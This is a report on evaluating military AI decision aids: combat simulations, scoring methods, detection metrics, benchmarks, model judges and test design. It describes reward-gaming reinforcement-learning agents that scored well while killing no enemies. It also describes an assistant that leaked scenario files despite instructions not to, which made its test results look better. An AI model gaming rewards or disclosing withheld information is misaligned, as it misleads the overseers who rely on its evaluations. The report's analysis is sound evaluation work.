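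Even as a test of those changes, the results are odd. Blue's speed setting went from a walking pace to highway speed, but its mean time to reach its goals fell by less than 2 percent, so something else in the scenario must have limited how quickly it reached them. Blue's mean time to reach its goals was also about an hour and a half shorter than its mean time to detect the enemy. Presumably the measures start from different moments or average over many separate detections, but in either case their names don't describe them well.

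Some measures in the hierarchy produced no usable data, so the team gave them the same values in both versions. This favored neither version, but part of each score is therefore invented, and those measures could not show any effect of the aid. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that missing data affected the scores, and they name OneSAF's limited ability to represent an aid as their main limitation. The study demonstrates a method, but its 4-point gain is not evidence that AI decision aids help battalions.

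### Objections to weighted scores

Even with a real aid and reliable data for every measure, a later study would still face objections to the scoring method, which researchers have argued over for decades. Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, argues that the method's rankings are arbitrary. The best-known symptom is rank reversal, in which adding a new option changes the order of the old ones.

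For example, suppose speed and troop protection have equal weight. Aid B is 3 times as good as aid A at protection, and A is 2.5 times as good as B at speed. In the original form of the method, the options' scores under each criterion add up to 1, so B gets 0.75 for protection and 0.29 for speed, an average of 0.52. A averages 0.48, so B ranks first. Then a third company offers aid C, which performs exactly like B. B's large share for protection is split with C, and its average drops to 0.33, while A's drops only to 0.35. A now ranks first, although neither A nor B has changed.

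Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009), in *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, reply that reversal is sometimes reasonable. For example, a shopper who slightly prefers one hat may switch to another if the shop has two of the first, to avoid meeting someone in the same hat. Where uniqueness has no value, as with most military equipment, they recommend rating each option against a fixed standard, which prevents reversal. The West Point team used fixed scales, so adding a third version of its battle would not have changed the scores of the other two.

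Dyer traces the arbitrary rankings to the assumption that experts can weight the upper levels of a hierarchy independently of the levels below. Fixed scales don't remove this problem, because an expert judging whether losses matter 3 times as much as time can fairly ask how many losses and how much time. Saaty and colleagues answer that the weights express importance and are not conversion rates between units. But an analyst who adds losses and minutes into one total is converting between them, at a rate that depends on where the scale for each measure begins and ends. Holder (1990), in *Some Comments on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, suggests replacing the 1-to-9 scale with a multiplicative one, while Saaty and colleagues say that proponents of other scales have not shown that theirs work better.

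Weights can also hide disagreement. Suppose half the experts say that losses matter 3 times as much as time, and the other half say the reverse. The usual way to combine their judgements is the geometric mean, which here is √(3 × 1/3) = 1, so time and losses get equal weight even though no expert considers them equally important.

| Whose weights | Losses : time | Total without aid | Total with aid |
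|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who put losses first | 0.75 : 0.25 | 50 | 43.75 |
| Experts who put time first | 0.25 : 0.75 | 50 | 61.25 |
| The combined group | 0.50 : 0.50 | 50 | 52.50 |

The combined score slightly favors the aid, but it reflects a view that none of the experts holds. Saaty and colleagues defend the geometric mean as the only suitable way to combine such judgements under fairly general conditions, and they ask why its result should be less valid if the group has agreed to use it. This is a good answer for a group making its own decision, but a weaker one when the score goes to an official who never saw the disagreement. In that case, the analyst should report the totals under each set of weights.

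In the same example, the aid gets more soldiers killed and still receives the higher total, so the total hides a serious failure. Any weighted sum allows this. Anyone who dislikes the outcome can give losses more weight, and a defender can say that the method is working as intended, since Saaty lists numerical tradeoffs among its purposes. But no ordinary weight can express a limit that a commander would never trade away, such as a ban on striking civilians. *WARBENCH* (2026), a set of tests for language models in military decisions, makes the related point that measures such as enemy casualties and captured ground leave out the legal and ethical constraints on a plan. The simplest remedy is to set minimum standards first and compute totals only for the options that meet them.

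### Simulations that contain a real AI model

Since 2025, several teams have connected working AI models to combat simulations, which removes the largest gap in the West Point design. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes one such project, also from West Point, to build a prototype meant to propose plans to small-unit leaders. The project uses reinforcement learning to train a software agent to lead a squad of about ten soldiers against an enemy squad of the same size, in a digital copy of a training village in California. The agent earns points for killing enemies and loses points for friendly deaths, so its reward is also a weighted total.

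Corbett trained five versions of the agent on a desktop computer that cost about $4,000 to $5,000. Each version took less than four hours to train, well within the six hours he allowed for planning.

| Version | Average reward | Enemy killed per battle | Friendly losses per battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Slower learning rate | 1.77 | 0 | 1 |
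| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No points for individual kills and losses | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 |

The mission was to destroy the enemy squad, and none of the versions did so acceptably. The three with the highest rewards killed nobody, so judging by reward alone would have made them look successful. The only version that killed anyone had one of the lowest rewards. Corbett attributes this to the agents settling too early on a path that was better than its neighbors but far from the best. The point values may have contributed. An agent gained 0.002 points for each decision that took it closer to the enemy, and a battle could last 5,000 steps, so an agent that made a decision at every step could earn up to 10 points by approaching. Wiping out ten enemies without loss earned about 9.5.

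The choice of simulated opponent can matter as much as the choice of AI. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, a study from Zhengzhou University in China, had language models plan air strikes and ran the plans in a two-dimensional simulation against layered air defenses. They tried different ways of controlling the defenders: a basic opponent called No_Brain, the language model GLM-5, and their own system, which predicts where the attacking aircraft will go. In the easier of two scenarios, the plans succeeded at these rates:

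| Model that wrote the plans | Against No_Brain | Against GLM-5 | Against the predicting opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 100% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% | 53% | 44% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 7% | 67% | 4% |

An evaluator who used only GLM-5 as the opponent would have judged Gemini's plans flawless and Qwen's fairly good. So a success rate from a simulation means little without a description of the opponent, and reporting results against several opponents is safest.

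Huang and colleagues also compared rankings of seven plans by a simulation, human experts and a language model. The experts, who read the plans, differed from the simulation only in swapping the top two. The language model swapped the simulation's fourth and sixth plans, placing fourth a plan that had suffered heavy losses in the simulation. This is some evidence that a plan can read well and still fail when an enemy reacts to it. It doesn't show that the experts or the simulation would be right about real air defenses.

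Neither project had a person working with the AI during the battle, but Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) did in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*. They connected an assistant built on OpenAI models to GESI, a combat simulation made by the company CAE, and had ten people defend a guarded site against intruders and other threats. In the busier scenario, participants investigated 84 percent of threats without the assistant and 67 percent with it, and resolved about 42 percent either way. Eye tracking showed they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant, which left less for the map. The participants were CAE employees with no military experience and the task was simple, so trained staff with a harder problem might benefit more. Still, the assistant's suggestions were mostly credible, and a study that modelled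 the assistant as extra information for Blue would have predicted an improvement.

The GESI study also ran into a problem peculiar to simulation. The assistant drew up its initial plan from the scenario files, which listed the coming threats, and users found that they could ask it what would happen next. The developers instructed it not to reveal this, but that did not work reliably. In an evaluation, such a leak would make an aid look far better than it would be in the field.

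Some teams use AI inside the simulation in other roles. Johns Hopkins APL (2025) tested whether a language model could replace the analyst who writes and revises the forces' plans in AFSIM, a widely used military simulation. In a wargame described in Small Wars Journal (2026), AI agents judged the outcomes of engagements. When the organizers described every friendly action in detail, the judgements kept favoring the friendly side and people had to correct them. The organizers found the results far more realistic when they described the same kind of plan more briefly. So if the two sides' plans differ in length or detail, this kind of judge could favor one because of how it is written rather than on its merits. An evaluator can check for this by rewording a plan without changing its content and seeing whether the winner changes.

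### How the Pentagon validates a simulation

All these results depend on whether the simulation resembles combat in the ways that matter. The Pentagon assesses this in three steps. Verification checks that the software works as its designers intended, validation checks how well it represents the real world, and accreditation is an official decision to accept it for a particular use. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets the rules for simulations whose results replace live data that an operational test needs. The West Point study was a research demonstration, so it did not have to meet these rules, but they show what a fielding decision would require.

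Testers must decide at the start how accurate the simulation has to be for its intended use. They then compare its predictions with live results under matching conditions, and they must use different data to build the model and to validate it. They set the number of trials with a power analysis, which estimates how much data they need to detect an error of a given size. Where there are no live data, they have to discuss the simulation's limits, and the lack of data may prevent accreditation for those conditions. Under DOT&E guidance, testers must also check that the components represent the real system when combined, not only separately.

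The manual distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which comes from chance and shrinks as runs accumulate, from systematic uncertainty, which comes from a constant error in the model and remains however many runs are made. The two are easy to confuse in a study with many runs. With 900 runs of each version, the West Point team could have estimated the change in losses quite precisely, but the estimate would still have been for a battalion with a speed setting of 88.99 km/h.

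The main obstacle to validating a simulation of a headquarters aid is the lack of live data. An army can fire hundreds of shells to validate a gunnery model, but it can't fight hundreds of battalion attacks with and without an aid. In such cases, the manual allows testers to break a model into parts and validate each part and the connections between them. For a decision aid, the staff would have to be one of those parts. Testers could give real officers the same planning problem with and without the aid, record how long they took and how often they misjudged the enemy's position, and feed those delays and errors into the simulation. The simulation would then make the battalion faster or better informed only to the extent that the real officers were, and it would also include their mistakes.

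### Where simulation helps most

Simulation is most useful for conditions that testers cannot create live. The manual's examples include enemy weapons the tester doesn't have and battles too large or dangerous to stage. Testers can also rerun a simulated battle with only one change, which is impossible with live troops.

Combat simulation can also help analysts decide whether an aid is worth building. They could rerun the West Point attack with Blue's orders arriving 10, 30 and 60 minutes earlier. If even an hour made no difference to losses, an aid that only saved planning time would have little value for that mission. If 10 minutes made a large difference, it would be worth measuring carefully how much time the aid saves real staffs. This test doesn't require a working AI model, so it is a better use of a simulation like OneSAF than trying to score an aid that the simulation can't run.

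Evaluators can often learn more from failures in simulation than from successes. Corbett's squad faced no artillery or aircraft, and the simulation did not let soldiers take cover in buildings. An agent that can't win such a simple fight is not ready to advise a squad leader, and finding that out took only a few hours of computing. A success under the same conditions would have justified a harder test, perhaps one that mixes live and simulated forces, but not fielding the agent.

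## Measuring the AI component on its own

Engineers usually score an AI model by itself before anyone tests the system with operators. They test a recognition model by running it on images in which people have labeled the targets, then comparing its output with the labels. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has a programme that builds shared software for this work. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) explains that the programme covers only models in isolation, partly because the same tools can then be used for many missions. The programme started with image classification and object detection.

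### Hits, misses and false alarms

Each object in a test image leads to one of four outcomes:

| | Model marks it as a target | Model does not mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Real target | True positive | False negative (a miss) |
| Something else | False positive (a false alarm) | True negative |

Testers calculate several measures from these counts:

- **Recall** is the share of real targets that the model marks.
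- **Precision** is the share of the model's alerts that are right.
- **The false-alarm rate** is the share of non-targets that the model marks by mistake.
- **Accuracy** is the share of all objects, targets or not, that the model gets right.

Suppose an area contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets, and a model has 90 percent recall and a 2 percent false-alarm rate. It marks 90 of the targets and 198 of the other 9,900 objects. Only 90 of its 288 alerts are right, so its precision is 31 percent.

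The low precision comes from the rarity of targets. If *r* is recall, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of objects that are targets, precision is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The same model gives very different results as *p* changes:

| Real targets among 10,000 objects | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 83% |
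| 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 10 | 9 | 200 | 4% |

Test sets often contain a far higher share of targets than real terrain does, because developers want many examples of each type. A company could therefore truthfully report 98 percent precision for a model that is wrong in two out of three alerts in actual use. Anyone reading such a figure needs to know the share of targets in the test set.

Accuracy is even less useful when targets are rare. The model above is 97.9 percent accurate, but a model that never marked anything would be 99 percent accurate. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook describes a more extreme case, in which a program that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack would be 99.99999 percent accurate but useless.

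### Thresholds and unequal costs

A recognition model typically gives each object a score, and the software raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more targets but causes more false alarms. Testers often plot recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, which produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

The best threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alert. The table below uses invented figures for the area with 100 targets. The last three columns give the total for all errors, counting each miss as 5, 20 or 100 false alerts.

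| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alerts | Miss = 5 | Miss = 20 | Miss = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 8% | 3 | 792 | 807 | 852 | **1,092** |
| Medium | 90% | 2% | 10 | 198 | 248 | **398** | 1,198 |
| High | 70% | 0.3% | 30 | 30 | **180** | 630 | 3,030 |

Each threshold is the best under one of the three assumptions, but a common summary measure, the F1 score, doesn't reflect this. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and here it is about 0.20, 0.46 and 0.70 for the low, medium and high thresholds. Choosing by F1 would mean using the high threshold even for a unit that must not miss a target. The guidebook points out that F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, which is wrong for most real missions. It advises testers to ask the troops how much each matters, and to check that the developers trained the model with the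 same priorities.

Errors of the same kind can also have very different consequences, because mistaking an ambulance for a tank is far worse than mistaking a rock for one. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 vehicles and gets 882 of 900 trucks right, 76 of 80 tanks and 4 of 20 ambulances. Its overall accuracy is 96 percent, although it misidentifies four in five ambulances. Averaging the accuracy for the three classes equally gives 71 percent, which at least shows that there is a problem. It is better still to report the accuracy for each class separately, along with what the model mistook the misidentified vehicles for.

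### Checking confidence scores

Some displays show a confidence score next to each alert. If the scores are calibrated, alerts marked "90% sure" are right about nine times in ten. To check this, testers group alerts by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right, as in this invented example:

| Stated confidence | Alerts | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 10 points |
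| 70% | 300 | 195 | 65% | 5 points |
| 55% | 200 | 110 | 55% | 0 points |

The average gap, weighted by the number of alerts in each group, is 6.5 points. This is known as the expected calibration error. The average doesn't show that the model is most overconfident at its highest confidence scores. Engineers can often correct overconfidence by rescaling the scores, using data kept out of training. This check needs a fair number of alerts in each group. With only 50 alerts scored at 90 percent, even a perfectly calibrated model could easily be right on anywhere from 82 to 98 percent of them.

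A model that is well calibrated in a test can be poorly calibrated in the field, because calibration also depends on how common targets are. Suppose half the objects in the test set were targets, as were nine in ten of those the model scored at 90 percent. That score raised the odds that an object was a target ninefold, from even to 9 to 1. If only one object in 100 is a target in the field, the same score raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 9 to 99, so only one in twelve objects with that score is a target. This assumes that the targets and the other objects look just as they did in the test.

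Calibration doesn't make a model useful, either. A model that gave each of the 10,000 objects a 1 percent chance of being a target would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help anyone find the targets.

### Four kinds of dataset

A model can score well by memorizing its examples, so testers need examples it has not met. The Department of Defense's 2024 manual distinguishes four kinds of dataset:

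| Dataset | Purpose | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers fit the model to it. It may not count as evidence of operational performance. | Developers |
| Validation | Developers use it to follow the model's learning and adjust its settings. It comes from the same population as the training data. | Developers |
| Test | It shows the capabilities and limits of the finished model. | Developers and testers |
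| Independent test | It shares no examples with the other sets. It has to represent real operations, include unfamiliar kinds of examples and allow for faulty inputs. | Testers only |

Data can leak between the training and test sets through near-copies. If a drone films 40 vehicles and engineers divide the video frames at random, almost identical pictures of each vehicle end up in both sets. The model can then pass the test by recognizing those particular vehicles. Keeping all the images from one site or day in the same set reduces this risk.

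Leaks can also happen without any copying, when developers use test results to choose between models. Suppose they test 20 versions on the same 600 targets, and each version has a true detection rate of 90 percent. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and if the versions' errors are unrelated, the best will score about 92 percent on average. The developers would then report a two-point gain that doesn't exist. The same thing can happen gradually with the shared test set, so testers need a set that developers never see. ImageNet, a public computer vision contest, used a similar safeguard. Its organizers withheld the test labels, and teams submitted their answers to a server for scoring, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023).

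Language models make leaks harder to rule out because they learn from huge amounts of text, which may include the test. *WARBENCH* gave models the opening of each scenario, checked whether they continued it with text from the historical record, and removed scenarios that a model seemed to remember. A more thorough statistical check worked only on models whose internal probabilities were available.

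Separate datasets can still be unrepresentative. If too many training pictures contain giraffes, for example, a model may detect giraffes where there are none, an error that the guidebook calls "giraffing". If the test pictures have the same imbalance, the error won't show up in the score. The National Academies also warn that covering all the inputs a model might receive is much harder than making sure each example is valid.

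Ordinary test images don't show how a model performs on inputs designed to fool it. The manual lists robustness against such inputs alongside accuracy, precision and recall, so testers have to test it separately. Even a complete set of tests would not cover every possible input. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) notes that changes too small to detect can sometimes alter a model's output.

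The score also applies only to the version tested. Engineers often compress models so they can run on small computers in vehicles, and the manual tells testers to consider the effects. In WARBENCH, compressing the small model Llama-3.2-3B from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers cut its rate of compliance with the law of war from 31 to 7.5 percent.

### Scoring written answers by fixed rules

A decision aid that writes plans or briefings is harder to score because two good answers can look different. The simplest solution is to ask only questions that have a known answer. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), a South Korean project with the defense company Hanwha Systems, built a benchmark of defense knowledge and reasoning from doctrine and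 news.

Multiple-choice scores are easy to collect and consistent, but a model can recognize the right rule without being able to apply it. One ARMOR question concerns an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. One wrong option forbids any civilian casualties and the other permits them without restriction, so a model could get the answer right just by choosing the balanced option. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, both from 2024, got about 95 percent of the questions right, which leaves little room to distinguish newer models. Even the small Mistral 7B got 81 percent. In WARBENCH, where models write their own plans, three small models followed the applicable legal constraints only 31 to 39 percent of the time. These were different and mostly smaller models, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that following the rules in a plan is much harder than recognizing them in a quiz.

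Automatic scoring can also measure the test setup. In *Mil-SCORE*, Palnitkar, Mao and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions about a training scenario by searching its maps, orders and spreadsheets. Each model had at most 10 steps per question, and if it ran out, its answer was marked wrong. GPT-4o got 58 percent right and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 22 percent, largely because Claude used up its steps describing what it intended to do. This result would matter for an aid with the same step limit, but it is poor evidence about which model understands military plans better.

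### Scoring by experts

Experts can judge an open-ended answer on its merits, but they are expensive and often disagree. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) uses detailed checklists intended to make expert judgements more consistent. Most of the team works for Scale AI, a company that sells AI services to the US military. The benchmark covers mission analysis, the planning stage in which a staff works out what its orders require before anyone proposes a solution. Each of the 10 invented crises comes with 10 to 12 documents, some incomplete or contradictory. Experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail items to grade the briefs written from these documents, including some that name a specific mistake to avoid.

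The best of 20 models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Across the 16 main models, the pass rate for required points was 58 percent when a single document stated the answer, 49 percent when the model had to combine several facts, and 33 percent when it had to infer the answer. About 60 percent of the failures were omissions. In one brief, for example, Claude Opus 5 wrote "willing regional partners" where the documents named seven governments.

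A brief's omissions and errors need to be measured separately, as do a recognition model's. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest listed mistakes but ranked fifth for covering the required points. The percentage of items right combines the two measures, because avoiding a listed mistake counts as a right answer. About 12 percent of the items are listed mistakes, so a blank page would score about 12 percent. The benchmark's weighted score corrects this by giving points only for required content and subtracting points for mistakes.

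Four trained planners graded the same 190 items to test whether experts would apply the checklists the same way. They split two against two on 26 of the items. Their overall agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is moderate agreement at best, even though the checklists use yes-or-no questions.

There is also no human score for comparison, because a planning team needs a week or more to write such a brief. The 62 percent therefore doesn't show whether the best model does better or worse than a real staff. It also doesn't show whether a brief with a higher score leads to a better plan. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest having experts rate whole briefs against the source documents, which would help with the second problem.

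### Scoring by other models

Experts can't grade thousands of briefs, so most of these benchmarks use a language model as the judge. MA-Bench used GPT-5.6, which agreed with the majority of the four planners on 78 percent of the items that had one, with a kappa of 0.54. When Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded the briefs, it ranked the models in nearly the same order.

GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 agreed with one another at kappas of 0.61 to 0.70, but with the planners at only 0.34 to 0.54. The models may therefore share errors that people don't make, which would make their agreement weaker evidence that they are right. Adding more model judges would not remove those errors.

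The judge, GPT-5.6, was least reliable on serious mistakes. On 22 items describing critical errors, it found the error in about 45 percent of cases, while the planners found it in about 9 percent. Confusing wording may explain part of the gap, since a "pass" on these items meant that the mistake was present. The finding that every model's briefs contain three to five listed mistakes on average depends on the judge's verdicts, so it is less reliable than the findings on omissions.

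Detailed instructions make model judges more reliable. In a WARBENCH test of only 27 cases, five models judging whether plans were legal matched human experts 89 percent of the time with expert checklists and 71 percent without them. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) found a similar effect on consistency in an AI-refereed exercise with 378 player actions. Rerunning the judges changed 3 to 6 percent of outcomes when they could only adjust a difficulty set by the rulebook, compared with 14 to 16 percent when they set the difficulty freely.

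A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. An evaluator who compares only success rates can also miss disagreements about individual outcomes. In Epstein's exercise, a panel of four model judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8 because most of the reversals cancelled out.

Model judges can also be too generous. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes a test in which language models took a Polish legal exam. GPT-4o gave their written work much higher grades than the human examiners did and missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses the examiners found. GPT-4o is now an old model and newer judges may do better, but fluent writing could mislead them too.

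Even with a good judge, a test may be too small to support the developer's conclusion. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) compared their company's small military model with GPT-5 and reported that it matched or beat GPT-5 on most tests. On 142 questions about cyber operations, at the medium reasoning setting, it made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5. The standard error was 56 percentage points, so the team called the result a tie, but the model could still be much worse than GPT-5. To demonstrate parity, the team would have needed to choose the largest acceptable difference in advance and ask enough questions to rule out anything larger.

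The cyber set was also the only one that an expert wrote without AI help. The model did significantly better than GPT-5 on a set of 5,000 general questions, but AI helped produce both those questions and the model's training data. The team removed close matches between the two, which prevents copying but may leave a shared style that favors its model. The team keeps the test sets secret for security reasons and offers audits only to US military and government staff, so other outsiders can't check them.

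### The display, the operator and the mission

The rest of the system can change what a model's score means in practice. The recognition model with 90 percent recall produced 288 alerts. If the display shows only the 100 with the highest confidence, the operator may never see some of the 90 correct alerts, which would make the system's recall lower than the model's. If the display shows all 288, the operator needs 48 minutes to check them at 10 seconds each, including 33 minutes on false alarms. Only an experiment can show whether the operator stays careful throughout.

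The mission determines how much the 10 missed targets matter. A commander may not care if they are supply trucks, but if they include the air-defense vehicles that the unit must destroy before its helicopters arrive, the mission could fail even though the model performed as advertised.

For a planning aid, the equivalent question is how a staff handles an incomplete brief. Experienced planners might fill the gaps quickly and still save time, but they might also overlook them, because omissions are harder to notice than wrong statements. The phrase "willing regional partners," for example, seems complete, but a planner would have to return to the source documents to find the seven governments it replaced.

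## Designing tests across varied conditions

A target-recognition aid that works well in dry daylight may miss many vehicles in snow, and a crew that catches its errors when things are quiet may miss them when the radio is busy. Testers can't try every set of conditions a unit might meet, so they have to choose some and estimate performance in the rest.

The basic steps of designing a test are the same for AI as for other equipment, according to Porter and colleagues. Testers identify the system's intended tasks, choose measurable outcomes, list the conditions likely to affect them, and pick test points from which they can estimate performance across those conditions. AI makes it harder to list the conditions and pick the test points.

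### Choosing the conditions

For a tank crew with a recognition aid, a first list might look like this:

| Factor | Example settings |
|---|---|
| Light | Day, dusk, night |
| Weather | Clear, rain, fog, snow |
| Terrain | Grassland, woodland, town, desert |
| Target type | Tank, truck, howitzer, missile launcher, ambulance |
| Concealment | None, camouflage net, partly behind trees |
| Sensor | Infrared, ordinary camera |
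| Jamming | None, weak, strong |
| Operator workload | Quiet, busy |
| Operator experience | New, practiced |

These nine factors have 17,280 combinations, even though the list is coarse. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook counts temperature, humidity, wind, sun angle and visibility as separate weather factors, and also includes bystanders, wildlife, friendly units and enemy actions. It puts the number of possible situations in the billions to trillions.

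Expert judgement can shorten the list of conditions to test, but experts may not know what a learned model responds to. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes an experimental method. Engineers remove one combination of conditions from the training data, retrain the model from scratch, and compare its performance on images with and without that combination. They repeat this for each combination, keeping the amount of data the same. With satellite images of aircraft, resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and the camera's angle from vertical affected neither.

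This takes a lot of computing and requires the training data, which a military often lacks for a model it has bought. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) points out that weaknesses are hard to find when little is known about a model's training data. It uses vision-language models, which handle both images and text, to look for conditions that lead a military vehicle classifier to make mistakes.

### Why factors have to vary together

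A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen settings. Its main advantage over changing one factor at a time is that it reveals interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose an aid has these detection rates:

| | No net | Camouflage net |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 95% | 85% |
| Night | 90% | 50% |

A tester who started with uncovered vehicles by day and changed one factor at a time would find that darkness lowers the rate by 5 points and nets lower it by 10. From the sum of those losses, the tester would predict a rate of 80 percent for netted vehicles at night, but the true rate is 50 percent. Nets lower the rate by 10 points by day and 40 at night, and a tester can find this only by testing nets and darkness together.

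Interactions between conditions can cause accidents. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak et al., 2024) cites a case in which a camera failed to recognize a white truck against a bright sky. The camera might have recognized a white truck on a dark road, or a dark truck against the same sky.

### Covering every pair

A full factorial design soon becomes too large. Combinatorial testing is a cheaper approach that covers every pair of settings, or every group of three, without covering every full combination. Take three factors with two settings each: day or night, net or no net, and parked or moving. They have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair:

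| Test | Light | Concealment | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | None | Parked |
| 2 | Day | Net | Moving |
| 3 | Night | None | Moving |
| 4 | Night | Net | Parked |

Each test covers three of the 12 pairs of settings. If the aid can't find netted vehicles at night, test 4 will show it.

Now suppose the aid fails only on netted vehicles that move at night. Test 2 has a moving vehicle under a net, test 3 has a vehicle moving at night, and test 4 has a netted vehicle at night. The aid passes all of them because no test has all three conditions at once. With three factors, testers must run all eight combinations to be sure of catching every failure of this kind.

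The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of factors. Nine factors with two settings each have 512 combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover every pair of settings. Thirty-five such factors have more than 34 billion combinations, but need only eight tests. Testers first remove impossible combinations, such as a dug-in howitzer that is moving. In an example in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), this leaves 34 of 36 combinations.

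*Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) notes that interactions among a few parameters cause most failures in conventional software. This is the basis for testing only pairs, but it is less certain to hold for learned models. A recognition model also finds some netted vehicles at night and misses others, whereas conventional software usually either passes or fails a given combination. Each row in the table therefore needs many images, and the design specifies only the conditions in which to collect them.

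A small design can also mislead testers about causes. Suppose the detection rates are those in the earlier table, and movement makes no difference. The four tests would give 95, 85, 90 and 50 percent. The two moving-vehicle tests average 87.5 percent and the two parked-vehicle tests average 72.5 percent, so movement would seem to raise detection by 15 points. That difference comes entirely from the interaction between nets and darkness, which testers would see if they ran the other four combinations. A pairwise design is therefore better for finding failures than for measuring the effect of each factor.

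Testers may need to run more tests to explain even a clear failure. If only test 4 fails, no single setting can be the cause, because night, nets and parked vehicles each appear in a test that the aid passed. The cause could be any pair of the three, or all three together. A fifth test with a netted vehicle moving at night would help, since a failure there would point to nets and darkness. Lanus and Freeman describe such follow-up tests for conventional software but know of no case where anyone has used combinatorial methods to locate faults in an AI-enabled system.

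### How many trials

After choosing the conditions, testers have to decide how many trials to run. They need 29 trials without a failure to show 90 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence. At the same confidence level, showing 99 percent reliability takes 299 trials without a failure, and showing 99.9 percent takes 2,995.

A test that allows no failures is hard on good systems. One that is truly 95 percent reliable, and so fails half as often as a 90 percent requirement permits, has only a 23 percent chance of getting through 29 trials without a failure. Allowing a failure or two makes the test fairer but longer:

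| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show 90% reliability | Chance that a 95% reliable system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 41% |

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that testers draw them from the conditions of use. Learned software strains both assumptions.

Trials that resemble each other are not independent. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, warns that radar images of the same vehicle from neighboring directions are nearly duplicates. Suppose a model correctly identifies all 300 images in a test, ten each of 30 vehicles. If it always succeeds or fails on all ten images of a vehicle together, the 300 images count as only 30 independent trials, which support a claim of 90 percent reliability instead of 99 percent. In less extreme cases, statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent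 trials by dividing the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of images per vehicle and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 images are equivalent to about 55 independent trials. Running the same image through a typical recognition model again adds no information because the output will be the same, but an agent built on a language model can vary from run to run.

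The second assumption fails when the test conditions differ from those of use. Testers could set a separate requirement for each condition, but showing 90 percent reliability in each of the eight combinations of light, concealment and movement would take 8 × 29 = 232 trials.

Retraining a model can make earlier trials out of date. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) notes that a model's behavior changes when engineers update its training data.

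### Getting more from scarce trials

In **sequential testing**, testers use the results so far to decide whether to continue and what to try next. If an aid fails three times in ten, the first failure takes three or four trials on average, so a test that allows no failures can usually stop long before the 29th trial. The autonomy guidebook recommends starting with large batches of cheap tests on single components to find where performance begins to break down. Testers can then concentrate the expensive tests on that region, because they learn little from conditions in which the system is sure to succeed or fail.

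The main risk is that testers stop or restart when it suits them. A system with exactly 90 percent reliability has about a 5 percent chance of passing the 29-trial test. If testers discard each failed attempt as a "practice run" and allow themselves five attempts, its chance of passing rises to 21 percent. They can avoid this by writing down the stopping rule in advance. Testing mostly in difficult conditions makes the failure rate higher than it would be in use, so testers have to weight the results by how common each condition is in use.

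**Bayesian methods** combine new trials with earlier evidence. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes work for the Pentagon's operational test office on combining results from contractors, developmental tests, live-fire tests, simulations and operational tests. The difficulty is deciding how much the earlier evidence should count.

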